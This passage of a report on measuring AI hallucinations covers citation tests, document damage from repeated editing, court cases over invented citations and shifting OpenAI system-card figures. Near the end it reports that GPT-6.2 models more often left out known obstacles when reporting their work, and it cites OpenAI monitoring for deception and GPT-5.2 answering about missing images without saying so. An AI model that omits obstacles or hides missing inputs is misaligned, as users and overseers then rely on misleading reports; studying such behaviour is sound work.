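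Results of this kind can also be too favourable if the test ignores broken links. Suppose ten of a report's 100 citations are fabricated and their links are broken. If 94% of the other 90 support their claims, the test reports 94%, but only about 85 of the 100 citations are good.

Citation scores also depend on how much support a source must give. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, measures citation recall and citation precision. For recall, a model judge looks for factual claims that need a citation, and any such claim without one scores zero. For precision, the judge decides whether each cited passage is relevant to its claim, and a passage counts as relevant if it supports some of the claim's key points. Under this rule, a clause that lets a tenant leave on nine months' notice could count as relevant to a claim that the tenant can leave on six months' notice. Relevance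 is useful for training, but a reviewer needs to know whether the source supports the whole claim.

HalluHard, a test by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), checks whether sources support a model's claims, which a reviewer needs to know. It starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding, and requires citations for factual claims. The judge retrieves the full text of sources, including PDFs, and compares it with what the model wrote. Leading models still hallucinated often. Fan and colleagues explain that hallucination gets worse over a conversation, as the text grows and early errors lead to later ones.

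### Damage from repeated editing

People often ask a model to revise a document several times, for example to reorganise it, shorten it and turn part of it into a table. Each revision can damage passages that were correct. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 310 sets of documents across 52 professional fields.

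Every edit in the test comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Software then extracts the important elements from both versions and scores their similarity. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg makes no difference, but changing it to 800 g costs many points. If $s$ is the original and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k$ edits, which make up $k/2$ round trips, then

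$$\text{score after } k \text{ edits}=\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten round trips, or 20 edits. The documents were short (3,000 to 5,000 tokens) and came with files on related subjects that the edits did not need. The last column below shows the share of runs with at least one critical failure, meaning a drop of ten points or more in a single round trip.

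| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

The first three models' weighted similarity scores fell by an average of 25 points, and the average drop across all 19 models was 50 points. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as a quarter of the document's content, but a 25-point drop in similarity does not mean that a quarter of the sentences were false.

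About 80% of the damage came from critical failures, even though average scores fell gradually. Between these failures, the models often reproduced a document almost perfectly, so a user who finds no errors in the first few edits has little assurance about the next one. Early scores were also a poor guide to later differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but 16 points apart after 20.

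Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. An altered figure is a hallucination, and it is harder to notice than missing content because the document still has the right length and headings.

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|
| Main test | 71.5 |
| With tools for reading and writing files and running code | 68.3 |
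| Without the unneeded files | 77.8 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 59.9 |

The model did less damage to documents when they were shorter and when it was given only the files it needed. Giving it tools didn't help, but the harness was basic and the model still often rewrote files instead of editing them with code. A product that edits only the selected paragraph should do less damage.

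Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models could edit documents almost without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored at least 98 in 11 fields after 20 edits. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, were harder than local changes.

DELEGATE-52 can also miss errors because it measures whether a model preserves information, not whether each edit is correct. If a model files a travel expense under "office supplies" and later merges all the files, the merge restores the original accounts and the score doesn't reflect the mistake. The test also leaves out the checks a careful user would make between edits.

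The study tested only models from March 2026 or earlier, and current ones probably preserve more. The score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

Asking a model whether a revised document still matches the original is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues tested general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, none explained more than 25% of the variation in their detailed scores. A firm can adapt their method to its own files. For example, it can ask an agent to turn a lease summary into a table and back, then compare every name, date, amount and condition with the original.

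## Errors that reached courts and clients

A hallucination in a draft does little harm if someone corrects it before the document is used. The errors in this section got past everyone who handled the document. Courts provide the best public record of such failures, because judges publish their decisions and others can look up the authorities a filing cites.

### The Charlotin database

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented or distorted. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025. He includes decisions in which the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some in which AI use was only alleged, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every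 use of AI in court.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest published count, 2,334 cases, on November 23. Earlier counts come from the database itself and from sources that noted its total at the time: the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

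| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

A running total like this almost always goes up, so the number of cases in each quarter is more informative. The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring the full quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

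Part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording cases. Based on the quarterly figures, about 944 of the current entries date from before 2026, but the database had only 712 entries at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Many of the 2,334 entries don't involve a punished lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and many entries record just a warning.

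### Invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed authorities

Charlotin labels the errors in each case. The 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026 had these labels, and one entry can have several:

| Type of error | Entries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented material, usually a court case | 42 |
| Real authority misdescribed | 28 |
| False quotation | 14 |

Twelve of the 50 had only invented material, and 30 combined it with one or both of the other errors. Another six had no invented material at all, and two had no label. Confirming that every cited authority exists would therefore have missed six of these filings completely and some of the errors in 30 more. Across the whole database in October, 933 of 2,203 cases (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

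Errors can also survive a correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he cited. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases decided. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

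### Sanctions in New York, Alabama and Georgia

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a New York federal court in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

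Penalties can rise when a lawyer repeats the error. In a more recent case, *Ibach v. Stewart*, decided on April 24, 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted his future filings and referred him to the state bar. Charlotin lists five invented authorities and three false quotations in the case. The lawyer had already learned that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent. He promised not to repeat the mistake, but his very next sentence cited more nonexistent cases, according to a justice's opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

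Hallucinations have also entered judges' orders. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia addressed invented and misdescribed cases in the work of both a prosecutor and a trial judge in *Payne v. State*. The trial judge had failed to catch the false authorities. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

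### The Deloitte report and other consulting work

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book he had never heard of that was attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

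In October 2025 the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the partial refund described in a news report that Willison quotes. The department said the recommendations had not changed. They may well be sound, but invented references make it hard for readers to tell which findings are supported by evidence.

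Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that a KPMG publication about AI also contained hallucinations. GPTZero reported the problem. It sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases, including one in South Africa, in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

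Outsiders found the errors in the Deloitte and KPMG reports because both were public. A confidential report to one client gets no such scrutiny.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Many of the filings in the database came from people using general chatbots. Legal research products search a collection of real cases before they answer, which should prevent most invented citations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested how well this worked. They preregistered the study, recording their questions and methods before running the test, so they could not drop questions that gave inconvenient results.

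Each tool received 202 questions. Some were about general legal doctrine, some about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some about a simple fact of a case. Others had a false premise, such as a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a decision she had joined.

| Tool | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
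| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

The researchers labeled each response for whether it was correct and whether its citations supported it. A response counted as accurate only if it met both conditions, and as a hallucination if it was wrong or misgrounded (backed by a citation that did not support it). Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete.

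Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at equal rates, but Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete. When incomplete responses are excluded, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's responses contained a hallucination, compared with more than two-fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's.

These rates are out of date because the products have changed. Even in 2024 they were probably higher than in everyday research, because the researchers chose questions that would expose weaknesses. The study still matters because it showed that searching real cases reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them, as some vendors had promised it would. Charlotin has since tracked vendors' marketing and found that most overclaimed and later backed away from their claims, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination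 marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

### What later tests have found

Later tests do not give an updated rate for the same products. In October 2025, Vals AI compared three other legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and lawyers. The AI tools scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combines accuracy with source quality, so it cannot be converted into a hallucination rate.

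Court records still link specialised legal products to some errors. In two orders from late April 2026, lawyers who had cited invented cases named LexisNexis products, and in a third the lawyer named Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Each lawyer had to pay between $1,001 and $2,500. The records link a tool to each filing but do not prove that the tool produced the error.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the case name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At those rates, a brief with 20 citations would contain an average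 of 0.2 false citations with GPT-4o and 1.3 with GPT-5.1.

This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in cases. But GPT-5.1 is a year old, and many people now use newer models or tools that search. The test also left out real cases cited for points they don't support. Newer models cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so checking them takes longer.

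Demir tested an error closer to misdescribing an authority. Each question in CaseHOLD, an existing legal test, gives a passage from a court opinion and asks which of five holdings (the points a court decided) belongs to the case the passage cites. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these". Six language models still picked one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models would probably do better. Even so, when no case supports a sentence, a model that has to provide a citation may use the closest case it can find.

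### Why a rising count can hide a falling error rate

An incident count depends on three quantities, and only one of them is an error rate:

$$C = N \cdot h \cdot d$$

$C$ is the number of cases in the database and $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI. $h$ is the share of those filings that still contain a hallucination when they reach the court, and $d$ is the share of those errors that end up in a decision the database includes. A hypothetical example shows how little $C$ reveals by itself:

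| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings ($N$) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with a hallucination ($h$) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those recorded ($d$) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cases in the database ($C$) | 200 | 400 | 200 |

In year 2 the error rate halves but the count doubles, because four times as many filings use AI. In year 3 the error rate stays the same but the count halves, because judges no longer write about every fake citation. The sharp rise in cases in 2025 and the fall in 2026 therefore don't establish whether models got worse or better. Even $h$ depends on more than the model, since it also falls if lawyers check more carefully.

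Nobody knows how many court filings have used AI, because courts do not record it and some users may not realise that they have used it. For example, the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a British crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. According to that report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

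Detection is uneven too. Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to get. An opponent with a subscription to a legal database can identify a fake case in minutes, while a person without a lawyer may have no way to check. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in legal briefs, a checking agent based on GPT-5 reliably spotted invented cases but caught 83% of misdescribed authorities and only 53% of wrong page references. If courts have similar difficulty, the database undercounts errors that involve real cases.

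Errors about a client's own files rarely appear in this record. Only one of the 50 entries from May involved an invented exhibit or submission, and nearly all the others concerned legal authorities. Models may misread contracts and accounts more often than this count suggests, because a judge can look up a precedent, but nobody outside the firm can tell that a memo gives the wrong notice period for a private lease.

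The records seldom identify the model. Vaquill found that the tool was only "implied" in 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers and "unidentified" in another 145. ChatGPT is named most often, but it is also very widely used, so the list cannot be used to rank products by reliability.

Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was involved. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that passage, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. Fake citations also existed before language models, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention one from 2009.

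An audit of documents avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. A court could do the same on a small scale by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year, which would give an error rate for all filings and show whether it was falling. To get the rate for AI-assisted filings, the court would also need to know which ones used AI.

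## Comparing one model release with the next

Developers release new models every few months, and each time a firm has to judge whether the new version makes fewer errors than the one it already uses. The first figures available are usually the developer's own, published on the launch page and in the system card, a report on the model's tests and risks that accompanies the release.

### Wrong claims and wrong responses

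OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of factual claims with any error, major or minor, and the share of responses with at least one major error. A grading model with web access picks out the claims in each response and checks them for errors. For GPT-5's reasoning version, the share of claims with an error was 65% lower than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower.

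When people checked the grader's claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but 25% disagreement is a lot when the error rates are around 1%. The grader is probably more useful for comparing two models than for measuring the exact error rate of either.

The error rate per claim and the share of responses with an error can also change by different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. (The first figure probably means 23% fewer wrong claims. If more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, no model could be right 23% more often.) OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per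 response. Suppose the error rate per claim falls from 2% to 1.54% while the average response grows from 20 claims to 25. If errors are independent, the share of responses with an error falls only from 33.2% to 32.2%.

The choice of prompts affects the comparison as much as the choice of measure. The GPT-5 tests used prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The GPT-5.5 card uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. These prompts produce more errors, which makes improvements easier to detect, but the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

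A test built on older models' mistakes can make a new model look better than it is, as with the screened questions in GDP.pdf. The advantage is probably greatest on OpenAI's later measure of how often a model repeats the exact error that the user flagged.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a third approach. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and uses another model to label the results. This keeps the prompts realistic, but the labels can be unreliable. In a similar test, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

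None of these tests shows much about how accurately a model works with a client's files. A grader that checks claims on the web cannot verify whether a private lease requires six or nine months' notice.

### OpenAI's figures from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives its overall error rates only in charts. Aigazine, a news site, reports these values:

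| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 was worse than the model it replaced. Aigazine calls the reduction one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 series, whereas OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, and both descriptions are defensible.

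Later system cards changed the method several times. The main ones are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update for ChatGPT, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last row gives a related finding for GPT-6.2 from the card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Date and model | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Result | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
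| August 7, 2025: GPT-5 Thinking | Typical of real use | Wrong claims; responses with a major error | 65% and 78% fewer than o3 | Start of the series |
| December 11, 2025: GPT-5.2 Thinking | Typical of real use | The same | 0.8% and 5.8% | None |
| April 23, 2026: GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Wrong claims; responses with any error | 23% and 3% fewer than GPT-5.4 | **Break:** new prompts, and minor errors now count against a response |
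| July 9, 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Responses with any error; repeats of the flagged error | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and significantly fewer repeats | **Break:** repeats replace wrong claims |
| August 6, 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Wrong claims; responses with any error | About 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant | **Break:** two more prompt sets, a different version of the model and a different comparison |
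| September 3, 2026: GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by users | Responses with any error; repeats of the flagged error | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | **Break:** return to the July measures |
| November 17, 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Tests of how models report their own work | Known obstacles left out of a report | More likely than with GPT-6 Astra | **Not comparable:** measures candour, not factual errors |

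The table cannot show how far the error rate has fallen since GPT-5, because no single measure was used for every release. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol then cut the rate by roughly another 60%. The two reductions would combine to a fall of about 81% (1 − 0.475 × 0.4) only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and settings both times.

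OpenAI's figures do not show how its models compare with Anthropic's and Google's, because its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives no results for any Claude or Gemini model on its internal hallucination benchmark. Comparing companies requires a test run the same way on all their models. Artificial Analysis runs one such test, the closed-book AA-Omniscience, and reports hallucinations as a share of the questions each model did not answer correctly. The latest rates are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

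### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave three successive figures for the model's hallucination rate within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page:

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
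| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

The middle version was online when the page became widely accessible. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

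This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two rates fell together, which suggests a change that affected both models, such as a different grader or setting. Both then returned to exactly their original values, so OpenAI probably restored the first results instead of running the test a third time. If a few points of variation are normal, a reader can't distinguish a rate of 4.2% from one of 2%.

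Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. They also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, which helps its marketing. Not every change to the page favoured OpenAI. For example, the scores of two Claude models rose on a health test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common but companies should report them.

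The 4.2% also probably doesn't measure factual errors in the usual sense. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, not under knowledge or professional work. Elsewhere on the launch page, it says Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 2.9. The benchmark probably counts false claims about what the model can do, such as saying that it has access to a tool it lacks. Such claims are hallucinations too, but a 4.2% rate on this test doesn't mean that 4.2% of the claims in a memo are wrong.

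### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison changes only the model. These examples show how much the other conditions can matter:

| Condition | What can happen when it changes |
|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-5 Thinking got about 1% of claims wrong on typical prompts with web search, but gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions on SimpleQA, a hard closed-book test. |
| Grader | After a slight change to its instructions, GPT-5 as a judge caught 46 of 68 ungrounded responses instead of 19. |
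| Harness | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with a more powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of questions at low effort and 6.2% at high effort. |
| Fallback model | When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question in OpenAI's run of a health test, Claude Opus 5 answered instead. |
| Tools | GPT-5.3 Instant cut hallucinations by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it, according to VentureBeat. |

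Both the questions and the tools differ in the first row, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The model version also has to stay the same. From August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to one version in ChatGPT's chat and a slightly different one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

Effort settings need care because developers can report them in different ways. In the August card, OpenAI says it ran its safety tests at the lowest setting available in the product, since most people use the model that way. The scores on the GPT-6 Astra launch page are "the maximum at any effort". As OpenAI revised that page, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and later said the higher score came from an effort level that customers could not buy.

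Choosing the best result from several settings also exaggerates performance. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of four settings and chance typically moves each measured score by three points. The highest of the four will be about 53% on average. For a hallucination rate, where lower is better, the published figure will be too low.

Comparing two models within one system card is therefore safer than comparing them across two cards. OpenAI usually takes its comparison figures from recent versions of the older models, and it warns that scores from earlier cards may not be comparable. The card's change log is also worth checking. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. A firm running its own comparison should run both models on the same files with the same settings, instead of relying on earlier results for the old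 model.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with identical conditions, two scores can differ by chance because a test includes only a limited number of tasks. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On the 70 workbook tasks in GDP.xlsx, Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%. The formula gives standard errors of 5.8 and 5.5 points. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squares:

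$$\sqrt{5.8^2+5.5^2}\approx 8.0$$

The gap is also 8.0 points, or about one standard error. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

These standard errors are upper limits because each model attempted every task five times, and repeated attempts reduce the variation if a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same task. The true values lie between these limits and about 2.6 and 2.5 points, which would be the standard errors if all the tasks were equally hard and the 350 attempts counted separately. The upper limits would apply if a model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, because the extra attempts would then add no information.

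Published margins of error can be too narrow for the same reason. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.2 card that the intervals for some of its tests reflect variation between attempts at the same problems, but not all the variation between problems. Such an interval shows how much the score might change if OpenAI reran the same test, but not how much it might change with different tasks, which is what matters to people working with their own files.

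#### Comparing the models task by task

A task-by-task comparison can be much more precise, because some tasks are hard for every model and others are easy for all of them. Looking at the difference on each task removes this shared variation. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For example, suppose that two models attempt 70 tasks once each. Model A passes 27 and model B passes 21, a gap of 8.6 points. The strength of the evidence depends on which tasks they pass:

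| Tasks passed by both | Only by A | Only by B | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 13 | 8.0 points | 38% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 3.9 points | 7% |
| 21 | 6 | 0 | 3.3 points | 3% |

In the first row, the models pass largely different tasks, and the gap could easily be due to chance. In the last row, A passes every task that B passes and six more, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better at this kind of work. Each model's overall score is the same in every row, so these cases look the same on a leaderboard that publishes only averages. A firm that runs its own test should keep the result for each task.

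Testing many categories at once also makes false positives more likely. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares realistic conversations across many kinds of bad behaviour and treats a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would look significant on average. An isolated finding, such as a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty, is therefore less convincing than it seems.

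#### Rare errors and missing test sizes

The same formula shows why the Stanford researchers wanted to know how many items OpenAI's hallucination benchmark had. If it had 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would mean 21 errors and 2% would mean ten. Treated as independent runs, the two results would differ by about two standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely but possible explanation. With 5,000 items, the difference would be more than six standard errors, and something other than chance must explain it. With 500 items or more, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would be too large to be due to chance in every version of the page.

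A test with no errors also leaves some uncertainty. If a model's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent documents is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rate of about 3%:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 3\%$$

A clean sample of 100 documents therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of documents:

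| Documents checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80% of faulty documents, the limit for 100 documents rises to 3.7%.

Detecting an improvement in a low error rate takes even more documents. If a new release halves the share of documents with an error from 2% to 1%, a firm would need to check about 2,300 documents from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Few firms can check that many, which is a good reason to test with prompts that often cause errors, as OpenAI does, as long as nobody mistakes the results for ordinary error rates.

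### Why tests rank models differently

A new release can improve on one test and get worse on another. When OpenAI monitored ChatGPT conversations for deception, which includes fabricating facts and citations, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But when OpenAI asked questions about images that it had removed, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 54% of the time, up from 34% for GPT-5.1. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as only a whole number, GPT-5.2's rate rose to 88.8%, while GPT-5.1's stayed at about 34%.

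OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized the format instruction over reporting that the image was missing. The two versions of the test support this, since looser format requirements reduced the rate of answering without the image by about 35 points. They do not explain why GPT-5.2 still answered more often than GPT-5.1 under the looser requirements. A firm that uses fixed forms should give the model an explicit way to report that something is missing.

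Two tests by the same company can also produce different rankings. These are Surge AI's scores for five models on workbooks and PDFs:

| Model | GDP.xlsx | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 34.2% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first of the five models on PDFs and last on workbooks. Chance may explain part of this difference, because Astra's lead over Argon on PDFs is less than one standard error, though Argon's lead on workbooks is about two. Models also have tools for the workbooks but not for the PDFs, so the tests differ in more than file type.

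The contrast is sharper for GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses often in closed-book tests but makes very few false statements in legal documents:

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 59% | 57% |
| Material hallucinations per task on Harvey LAB-AA | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Rubric criteria met on Harvey LAB-AA | 93.8% | 91.0% |

The two models have almost the same closed-book rate, yet Fable 5.2 averages about 12 times as many material hallucinations in legal work. Several explanations are possible, and most are untested.

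One possible explanation is that the legal test supplies the client's files, so a model has less need to guess. Hu and colleagues' scientist test supports this. Access to the files helps to explain why a model that guesses from memory can still write an accurate memo, but it cannot explain the difference between the two models, because Fable 5.2 had the same files.

Training may explain the low count in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says that it gave the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, targeted training for professional work and taught it to use only the relevant context in its documents. In a customer testimonial on the launch page, Harvey's head of applied research says that GPT-6 Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions". Nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether the training caused the low count. One test would be to compare versions of the model with and without that training, which only OpenAI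 can do.

Another possibility is that GPT-6.2 Astra writes less and so has fewer chances to make an error. It met slightly more of the rubric criteria than Fable 5.2 did, so its low count doesn't seem to come from leaving out what the client asked for, but it could still include fewer extra details. Counting hallucinations per 100 claims instead of per task would show whether this explains the difference.

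The grader, another OpenAI model, may also have missed some errors. Even if the low count is accurate, it covers only false statements. In OpenAI's tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. If an agent couldn't open a file and didn't say so, its memo might mislead the lawyer relying on it without containing a false statement.

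## Reviewing a document before it is used

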